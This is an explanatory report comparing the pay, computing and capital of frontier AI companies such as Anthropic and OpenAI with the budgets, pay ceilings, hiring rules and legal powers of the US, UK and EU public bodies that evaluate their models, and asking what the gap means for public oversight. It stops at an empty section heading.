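# Government and company talent and resources in frontier AI, and what the gap means for public oversight

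## Who builds frontier AI and who is meant to oversee it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few small public bodies are responsible for examining what those systems can do. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbot, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first six months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests such systems for dangerous abilities, says its funding is £66 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every two days.

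The comparison is rough, because part of Anthropic's bill pays for running Claude for customers, and the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in public research programmes. Even so, many people infer from gaps of this size that the public cannot properly oversee frontier AI. That inference has several steps and depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

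### What a frontier model is and what it takes to build one

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest anyone has reached so far. A chess program that can beat every human player is not a frontier model, because its ability is limited to chess. A model can be at the frontier when its developer releases it and well behind a year later, because newer models have surpassed it.

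Official terms for AI differ from place to place. European law uses "general-purpose AI model" and places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks". In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring American agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

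Developers train the models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT in stages. They first have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Further training on worked examples and graded attempts teaches the model to follow instructions, write working software or carry out tasks with many steps. Throughout this process, and especially before release, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Nobody can yet determine those properties with much confidence by examining the weights, so companies and governments depend heavily on testing.

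All this takes skilled people, compute, data and capital. Anthropic's figures are unusually well documented because the company had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, cites the filing's figure of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Not all of them are researchers.

Compute means processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, for training, running and testing models. It is Anthropic's largest expense. The spending includes cloud fees, data centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Developers also have to reserve compute years ahead. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half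 of it due by 2030.

Data is harder to price. Developers collect text, code and images on a vast scale, and add examples and ratings that people or other models produce for training. Developers raise capital to pay for the rest. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held most of it. It took in over $107 billion more in November, from its public offering and from private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they also rent it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models.

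At the end of 2026, the leading builders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops the Gemini models. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also train large general models. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Musk has agreed to rename it SpaceXSI. Europe has Mistral AI, a French developer. Chinese companies compete as well, often with open-weight models, which anyone may download. Britain has no major developer of its own, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Most governments that want to examine a frontier model are therefore dealing with a foreign company.

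### The public bodies and what they may do

The American evaluation body (here "the US centre") is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

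The centre may make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. The centre's official remit also includes assessing foreign models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk's company.

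Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes this point using the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but had only a marginal role in the decision. The US government can therefore coerce AI companies, but the office with the specialist evaluators does not have that power.

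The UK institute also dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. It has no regulatory power, but it may test leading models before and after release if their developers agree, and it advises ministers on the risks it finds.

The institute's access rests on voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* illustrates. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and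 created, whereas the institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Australia, Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have set up similar bodies.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and order corrective measures, backed by fines.

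*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The office first requests information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. If the answers are not enough, or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If it finds a breach of the law or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or, at the extreme, withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also make commitments that a developer offers legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

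A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The law binds all of them whether or not they signed. Of the three public bodies, only the AI Office can compel an AI company to answer its questions.

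### Transparency, scrutiny and public oversight

People who worry about AI companies often ask for "transparency" when they want something more. Transparency is how much information about a system and its developer is available to others, and to whom. Who gets the information matters as much as how much is shared, because a company may tell a regulator a great deal and the public very little. Scrutiny means that people outside the developer check whether what it says is true and complete. Public oversight is scrutiny on the public's behalf by people who can demand changes and must account for how they use that power.

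Suppose a company publishes a report of several hundred pages on its new model. Every result in it may be sound, but if nobody outside the company can repeat the tests or see the underlying records, the report provides a lot of transparency without any scrutiny. Now suppose a government agency spends a month testing the same model, finds a serious flaw, tells the company and publishes nothing. The model has been checked independently, but the public knows no more than before and cannot judge whether the agency did its job well or whether the company fixed the flaw.

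The case of the silent agency is plausible. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the US centre announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessment reports, according to Transformer. However, the centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. NIST is also inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance about evaluation methods, though this guidance gives the public no test results.

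Car safety is a useful comparison because a single agency combines the parts of public oversight. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the American road safety agency crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, analyses the data, shares them with the public and prescribes national safety standards. The agency has authority over manufacturers, and outsiders can see much of the basis for its decisions.

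In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's 2023 founding statement, the British government argued that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", since developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. It added that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. These aims conflict, because the more a test depends on secrets, the less of it a government can publish and the harder it is to hold the testers to account.

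Independence is an examiner's freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without the consent of the party being examined. Sunak put the idea more simply to The New York Times: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Independence comes in degrees, since an examiner may be free to reach any conclusion but still need the company's permission to see the model or publish its findings.

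### The argument from the resource gap

The common argument that the gap in talent and resources weakens public oversight runs as follows.

1. Governments cannot match what AI companies pay.
2. Governments lack AI experts for that reason.
3. Companies develop frontier capability because the people and the money are there.
4. Work inside companies is less visible to the public.
5. Outsiders without comparable people, compute and access cannot check that work.

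Therefore public oversight of frontier AI is weaker.

People who argue that oversight is weaker seldom say what it is weaker than. The most natural reading is that it is weaker than it would be if public bodies had staff and equipment on a scale closer to the companies'. The claim that oversight of AI is weaker than oversight of cars or medicines is a different one, and it could be true for reasons unrelated to pay.

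Companies might pay AI experts far more than a government can, while the government's shortage of experts has some other cause, such as slow hiring or unstable leadership. Enough specialists may also accept less money for public work, in which case there is a pay gap but no serious shortage. A government that raises salaries will gain little if its main problem is taking nine months to make an offer.

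The premise about where capability develops has a similar weakness. A government that paid its researchers as well as any company does would still have no frontier model without the chips and the capital, so the pay gap may explain less about where frontier work happens than the argument implies. On visibility, the premise depends on what a company is compared with. A university laboratory probably shows the public more, but a military laboratory working under classification might show it less, and moving AI development into public hands would then make the work harder to see.

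The premise about checking groups people, compute and access together, although an outsider may have one without the others. A small team with full access to a model and its records might learn more than a large, well-equipped team with little access. Checking also doesn't always require the resources that building does. A financial auditor can find false entries in a bank's accounts without being able to run a bank, but it would take evidence to show whether people who could not build a frontier model can likewise check one.

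Public oversight involves powers and duties as well as knowledge, so a gap in talent and resources does not by itself show that a government cannot oversee AI companies. A legislature can require a company to hand over test results, or place the burden of proving safety on the developer, without hiring a single machine-learning researcher. Someone must still understand what the company hands over, which requires state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including the staff, money and information to do so. Conversely, a public body with excellent evaluators and all the computing they need could still provide little public oversight if it cannot require a company to act on its findings and never has to explain itself to the public.

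## How company pay and government pay are set, and how far apart they are

AI companies usually give skilled employees a salary and a stake in the company, while governments can offer only a salary. Whether governments "cannot match" company pay therefore depends on how one values the stake, which may end up worth many times the salary, or nothing if the company fails.

### How a company package is built

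Companies rarely publish what they pay individual employees, but in the United States they must state a salary when they apply for visas for foreign staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cites Business Insider's count of these filings from before the summer of 2025. OpenAI was paying 29 technical employees between $200,000 and $530,000 a year, and Anthropic was paying 14 between $300,000 and $690,000. These figures exclude equity (company shares or rights to shares).

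Companies grant equity mainly as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it gains value only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share at a later date. Both vest gradually, commonly over four years, and employees who leave early lose the part that has not vested. Many companies also set a "cliff", a minimum period of service before anything vests. OpenAI had a six-month cliff but has abolished it, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. This makes joining less risky for recruits, because their equity starts to vest immediately.

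The last component is the retention bonus, a one-off payment to stop somebody leaving. In August 2025, after Meta had recruited more than 20 people from OpenAI, OpenAI gave bonuses to some of its researchers and engineers, some worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, puts OpenAI's equity awards for 2025 at an average of about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. After adjusting for inflation, the Journal found that this was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI had shown the underlying data to investors in the summer of 2025, so the figure for the whole year must rest partly on a forecast.

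According to its prospectus, Anthropic had $1.711 billion in personnel costs from July to September 2026. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that this comes to about $107,000 a month for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. That figure includes much more than salary. About $1.1 billion of the total was the accounting cost of shares, and the rest covered wages, bonuses, benefits and the employer's payroll contributions, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. Without the shares, the cost is roughly $460,000 per employee per year.

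The monthly figure is too low in another respect, because it omits some of Anthropic's stock units. These vested only if the company went public, and accounting rules kept their cost off the books until it did. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports the company's estimates of a $8.2 billion charge on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over about two years. The total is around $6 million per employee, based on the September workforce, although some of it may belong to people who have since left.

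### Why companies bid so high

Few people have helped to train a frontier model, and most of them already work for one of the handful of companies competing to hire them. This competition has driven up pay. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some researchers and executives at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million and that nobody had yet accepted one, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The largest packages covered several years of work, and very few people received such offers.

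The possible gain from one good hire is also very large. An engineer who found a way for Anthropic to do the same work with 1% less computing would have saved the company about $90 million in the first half of 2026. Most engineers will never find such a saving, but a company can afford to pay many people well in the hope that one of them will. Personnel costs were about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than 200% in 2023. A public evaluator may prevent a great deal of harm, but this brings the agency no revenue to hire more evaluators.

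Paying in shares makes high bids even easier, because a company can issue shares without spending cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. If a company with 100 shares issues five more to its staff, the owner of one old share holds 1/105 of the company instead of 1/100. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in the year before Meta's campaign. Investors tolerate dilution as long as the company's value grows faster than their stake shrinks. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. A government has no shares to issue, so it pays its staff in cash from a budget that a legislature has to approve.

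### How the United States sets federal pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and ten steps in each grade. A job's grade depends on its difficulty and the qualifications it requires. Staff move up the steps with time in the job and acceptable performance. In 2026 base pay runs from $22,584 at the bottom of grade 1 to $164,301 at the top of grade 15, according to My Federal Retirement.

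A locality payment then raises the base by a percentage that depends on where the employee works. *Salary Table 2026-RUS*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, gives 17.06% for places without their own rate. FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* lists 46.34% for the San Francisco area.

Finally, the law caps base and locality pay together at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* sets level IV at $197,200 and level I, the highest, at $253,100. The cap stops most career officials from earning more than the appointees above them. It also changes only when the official rates for political jobs change, and politicians seldom want voters to see them raising those rates.

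For an employee at the top of grade 15 in San Francisco, base pay of $164,301 plus the 46.34% locality adjustment would come to about $240,400, but the ceiling cuts this by $43,200. On the 2026 rates, a grade 15 employee there reaches the ceiling at the third of ten steps and gets no increase from the remaining seven. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* shows that the ceiling takes effect in Dallas only at the eighth step. In places without their own locality rate, the top step pays about $192,300, so the ceiling has no effect. The ceiling therefore reduces government pay most in the expensive cities where AI companies also recruit.

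Some agencies have replaced the 15 grades with a few wide pay bands, which give managers more freedom to set a recruit's starting salary. One is the Commerce Department, which includes the US centre. Its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) merge grades 13 and 14 into one band and give grade 15 its own, but the highest band still stops at $197,200. Pay bands at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also stop at $197,200, according to its *2026 Pay Tables* (2026).

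The US centre's adverts follow this pattern. In December 2025 NIST (2025) offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco. By February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed $121,785 to $197,200 for a post assessing frontier models. The difference is the annual rise of about 1% that most civilian federal staff received. Evaluators at the top of that range earn roughly what OpenAI's lowest-paid visa applicants did, and less than a third of the highest salary in Anthropic's filings.

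#### Degrees, experience and the young engineer

A young engineer may not get near the top of the range. Under the general federal rules, applicants with little work experience qualify through their education. A bachelor's degree ordinarily qualifies them for grade 5, or grade 7 with high marks. A master's qualifies them for grade 9 and a doctorate for grade 11. Entry grades for research jobs are somewhat higher. In San Francisco in 2026, grade 5 starts at $50,925 and grade 11 at about $93,400. Someone who left university at 20 to build AI systems has no degree to count towards a grade, even if the systems are good.

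The US centre can partly get around this. In an advert for engineers to work on the security of AI agents, NIST asks for a year of specialised experience and does not accept education instead. Unpaid work counts, so a strong record on open-source projects could in principle be enough, but it must be equivalent to grade 12 work for the lower of the two pay bands and grade 14 work for the higher. A gifted 23-year-old might persuade a reviewer that they have the experience for the lower band, but will struggle to qualify for the higher one. AI companies have no such rules and can pay a recruit whatever they think that person is worth.

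#### Ways above the normal scale

Agencies can pay more in several ways. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, earn $151,661 to $228,000 in agencies with a certified appraisal system, according to FederalPay's *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables*. Senior scientists who do not manage people can have a similar maximum. Agencies may also pay recruitment and retention bonuses, typically up to 25% of salary a year. A full bonus would bring a scientist at the ceiling to $246,500. Most employees' total pay in a calendar year may not exceed level I, or $253,100, and any excess is paid the following year.

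Critical position pay allows the highest salaries. An agency can seek permission to pay up to level I for a post that needs an extremely high level of expertise, and the President can approve more. The law allows no more than 800 such posts across the government. A few exceptional evaluators could therefore earn $250,000 or more without new legislation, but that is still below the lowest of Anthropic's 14 salaries, and it includes no shares.

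The annual pay rise does little to help. A 1990 law contains a formula meant to bring federal pay closer to pay elsewhere, but it lets the President substitute a smaller increase, and presidents routinely do. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Freezes 2027 Civilian Federal Pay, Carves Out Law Enforcement Increase*, the formula would have raised base pay by 3.1% and locality pay by an average of 20.6% in 2027, and the locality increase alone would have cost $26 billion in the first year. President Trump proposed no increase for most civilian staff. According to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026), the freeze becomes final only when the President signs an order, usually in December. Even the full formula would have given nothing to an employee already at the ceiling, so a larger general rise would not have helped the US centre keep its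 most senior staff.

### The British and European scales

The UK institute pays far more than an ordinary civil service job at the same grade. Its first adverts for technical staff, in 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000. By 2025 it was advertising research scientist and engineer jobs at five levels, with pay from £65,000 to £145,000. Each package combines a salary on the standard civil service scale with an allowance for technical skills. At the most senior level, the allowance of about £76,000 exceeded the salary of about £69,000.

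The EU AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, on fixed-term contracts under the general staff rules of the EU institutions. In 2025 the category for graduate-level work, which requires a university degree, paid from roughly €4,000 to a little over €8,000 a month. Starting grade depends mainly on years of experience. The pay is better than it looks because staff pay a tax to the EU in place of national income tax, and those who move from abroad usually receive a 16% allowance. Even so, the AI Office pays its specialists less than the UK institute, which has no legal powers over AI companies, although the AI Office's powers over them are the strongest of any such office.

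### A comparison in London

London is a good place to compare company and government pay because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute all recruit there, and British companies must publish accounts showing their staff costs. OpenAI's UK subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, double the year before. Its accounts, which the Guardian reported in October 2026, show £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share-based pay, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That averages £2.32 million per person, including about £795,000 in wages.

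The full package is 17 to 27 times the pay offered in the institute's 2023 adverts, and wages alone are 6 to 9 times that pay. The table below uses the 2025 adverts, which are a better match because they date from the same year as the accounts. It also includes OpenAI's figure for the year before and the 2024 accounts of Anthropic's UK arm, which had 43 staff, as reported in City AM's *Anthropic*.

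| Average per employee in London | Amount | Multiple of the institute's highest level (£145,000) | Multiple of its lowest level (£65,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, wages and shares | £2.32 million | 16 | 36 |
| OpenAI, 2025, wages only | £795,000 | 5.5 | 12 |
| OpenAI, 2024, wages and shares | £1.1 million | 8 | 17 |
| Anthropic, 2024, all staff costs | £560,000 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic, 2024, wages only | £286,000 | 2 | 4 |

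The multiples range from 2 to 36, depending on several choices about what to compare. A company's average pay set against the institute's most junior pay exaggerates the gap, so the column for the highest level is fairer. Including pensions changes the gap little, because the government contributes about 29% of base salary, or about £20,000 at that level, while OpenAI UK spent around £25,000 per person on pensions and other benefits.

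The average also describes very few people at OpenAI. Its London office employs sales, marketing and government affairs staff as well as researchers, and the highest packages go to the people who build its most advanced models, according to the summary of the Guardian's report in IT之家's *OpenAI 伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超 230 万英镑，堪比英超球星*. The office had about 30 researchers in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. If 30 of the 110 staff in the accounts were researchers and the other 80 received £300,000 each, the researchers would have averaged £7.7 million. The true split is not public, but any plausible one leaves most of the office well below the £2.32 million average and a few people far above it.

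The institute does not compete with OpenAI for salespeople, so the average may understate the pay it has to compete with when it tries to hire a leading researcher. But the average may overstate the competition for most of the people the institute needs, who design tests, write the software to run them and interpret the results, because bidding has been fiercest for people who can make models more capable. The two groups are different but overlap, since both need to know how models work.

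Companies still pay well for safety work. OpenAI advertised for a "Head of Preparedness", a post concerned with the risks of its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The salary alone is 2.8 times the US federal pay ceiling. This is one senior job and a poor guide to what a junior evaluator earns, but it is the closest available figure for what companies pay for the work that the public institutes do.

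#### What the shares are worth

The shares are the largest part of OpenAI's London package and the hardest to value. The £167.8 million is an accounting cost, and OpenAI did not pay that amount to anyone. OpenAI is not listed, so in practice its staff can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors, as it did in October 2025.

Anthropic's listing showed how quickly such wealth can change. The company sold shares at $83 in November 2026. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The next day they traded at around $87.28, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that price, an employee's 10,000 shares were worth almost $99,000 less than at the previous close, or half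 a year's pay at the US federal ceiling. Most staff could not have sold in time. Under the filing's staged restrictions, eligible employees could transfer up to 10% of their holdings from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company published its annual results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

A cautious applicant might therefore count the shares at well below their stated value, though so far that would have meant underestimating them. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for employees and other shareholders to sell stock at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the November offer price. Employees who joined early have gained the most. Anthropic's outstanding stock options let holders buy shares at an average of $2.89, and at the end of June the options were worth $98.2 billion on paper. The company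 had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. It has not disclosed how the options are spread among its staff, but a new recruit should not expect gains on that scale.

Comparing cash pay alone, without shares, gives the lowest defensible estimate of the gap. On this measure, the companies in these comparisons pay between about the same as the public pay ceiling and five or six times as much, depending on the company and the job. OpenAI's lowest visa salary was close to the US federal ceiling, while Anthropic's average London wage in 2024 was twice the UK institute's top rate. A government could choose to close gaps of that size, but matching total packages would take a far larger budget than it has now. At OpenAI UK's average package, the institute's entire £66 million a year would employ 28 people.

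### Whether the ceiling is a choice

The United States has decided before that the General Schedule, the normal federal pay scale, was too low for people who examine powerful companies. In 1989, after hundreds of mortgage lenders called savings and loan associations collapsed, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. It allowed the main federal bank regulators, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to set pay outside the General Schedule. The law also required them to keep their pay and benefits comparable, so that they wouldn't bid against one another for the same examiners. Congress gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in 2002, and later to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

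Some of these agencies have paid senior staff more than $250,000 a year. A statute limits a technical specialist's pay to $197,200, and Congress could exempt the US centre from that limit, as it exempted the bank regulators.

The bank regulators, however, received a source of funding as well as permission to pay more. The Comptroller's office is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and the deposit insurer by premiums from the banks it insures, so neither has to ask Congress each year for money to raise salaries. The US centre depends on annual appropriations. If Congress lifted its pay ceiling without increasing its budget, the centre would have to choose between paying evaluators more and hiring more of them. A levy on AI companies could fund both, though an examiner funded by the companies it examines needs protection from their influence.

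Congress aimed for salaries high enough to compete for bank examiners, and the bank regulators never tried to match what the most successful bankers earn. An examiner at the Comptroller's office may earn far less than a trader at a bank under examination, but Congress still kept bank supervision. An equivalent salary for experienced AI evaluators would be perhaps $300,000 to $500,000, which is within the range in the AI companies' visa filings but well below their full pay packages. No public body in the United States, Britain or the EU currently advertises technical AI posts at that level.

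## Whether pay is what keeps experts out of government

A wide pay gap does not necessarily leave public evaluation bodies short of experts. A well-staffed body needs at most a few hundred specialists, so it could fill every post even if nearly everyone in the field turned it down.

Agencies rarely publish records of who declined government job offers and why, which would be the most direct evidence of what keeps experts away. The debate therefore relies on officials' testimony, the results of recruitment drives and comparisons between countries.

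### The case that pay decides the matter

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government finds it hard to recruit people in general. He said people who can test AI models are even harder to recruit because they can easily earn more at a company (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The Biden administration, which disagreed with Trump's on much of AI policy, had reached the same view two years earlier. In *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a progress report on a recruitment drive, the Executive Office of the President conceded that government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles.

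The argument is most convincing for experienced researchers. A person on the lowest salary in Anthropic's visa filings, $300,000, would lose $102,800 a year by moving to a federal job at the pay ceiling. Over two years, that is more than $200,000 in cash, plus any unvested shares, which could easily be worth more. The loss is larger for more able researchers, because companies offer more to the people they most want while the federal ceiling stays the same. An agency might therefore fill all its posts and still have nobody who knows how the newest models are trained, a shortage that a count of vacancies would not reveal.

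Low pay also makes other obstacles worse. Someone choosing between two similar salaries may put up with a four-month wait or an old laptop for the sake of interesting public work, but someone taking a large pay cut is less likely to.

Kratsios's explanation is plausible, but it rests on an official's judgement rather than on measurement. As a remedy, he asked for the resources to bring talented people in for "tours of duty", short spells in government before they return to industry. This makes sense only if enough of them will accept lower pay for a while.

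Some experts have already been willing to accept government pay. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making its models behave as intended, is head of AI safety at the US centre, according to Transformer. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in April 2026 to become the centre's director on a government salary, but the administration replaced him within days. More people may soon be able to afford to work in government, because Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its early employees rich. They would probably have to sell their shares, or stay out of decisions affecting the company, before they could examine its models.

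### What else turns candidates away

#### Slow hiring

A company can make an offer within weeks of a first interview, but federal agencies often take months. The Government Accountability Office took about 103 days on average to fill its most important jobs in fiscal 2024, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Ordinarily, personnel specialists check applicants against the written requirements, rate and rank those who qualify, and send a shortlist to the hiring manager, who holds interviews and makes a tentative offer. The offer becomes final only after background checks. A strong candidate will probably receive another offer with a deadline in that time, and the agency may lose that person before anyone has discussed salary.

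OPM, the federal personnel agency, lets agencies fill AI jobs faster through "direct hire", which skips the rating and ranking of applicants. The Executive Office of the President reported that only about 30% of federal adverts for AI-related jobs used this authority during the 2023–24 recruitment drive. Part of the hiring delay therefore comes from how personnel offices work, and an agency could reduce it without new legislation or higher salaries.

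#### Clearances and citizenship

Tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking can involve government secrets, so the people who run them need a security clearance. Investigators check a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past addresses, which can take many months for somebody who has lived abroad. Until the clearance arrives, a new employee cannot do the classified part of the job. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names clearances, slow hiring and conflict-of-interest restrictions as the main obstacles to bringing outside experts into government quickly.

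Security clearances have become more important since June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), agencies will use classified benchmarks to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify under the order. An evaluator without a clearance may not be able to find out why a model qualified.

Citizenship rules exclude some experts whatever the salary. With narrow exceptions, ordinary US federal jobs are open only to American citizens and nationals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's visa filings covered a total of 43 technical employees, none of whom the US centre could normally have hired. The EU AI Office generally recruits citizens of EU countries, which excludes most British and American researchers. Britain's looser rules let Irish and Commonwealth citizens apply for most civil service jobs, so the UK institute can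 consider a Canadian or Indian researcher, although the higher levels of security vetting usually require several years' residence in Britain.

#### Weak computing

AI researchers who cannot run experiments soon fall behind those who can. Someone who spends two years in a badly equipped office may lose more through weaker career prospects than through lower pay. For its 2024 progress report, the Biden administration surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. About half lacked the data, software or computing power they needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half knew of no clear procedure for requesting it. The survey was small, and many of the agencies have little to do with frontier models, so it is weak evidence about conditions at the US centre. It does suggest that an agency can recruit specialists and then leave them unable to do their work.

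#### Unstable politics

Government jobs have traditionally offered security in return for lower pay. That bargain looks worse after the recent cuts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps defend civilian networks, has lost roughly a third of its staff. DiMolfetta reports that House Democrats have asked Congress's auditors to find out what the agency can no longer do.

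The turmoil at the US centre has been in its leadership, and accounts of Burns's removal differ. The White House abruptly asked him to resign days after he began leading the centre, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department said Burns was still completing the entry formalities when it selected Chris Fall to lead the centre. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

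Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who heads its parent agency, NIST, was filling in. Hiring someone at the centre would take longer, at the Government Accountability Office's average pace, than the time between Fall's selection and departure.

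Only a few employers give people experience of building frontier models. If a dispute between one of them and the White House can end an appointment in days, leaving a secure job for public service becomes riskier for everyone who has worked at that company. A higher salary would compensate for some of that risk but would not remove it.

#### Unclear mandates

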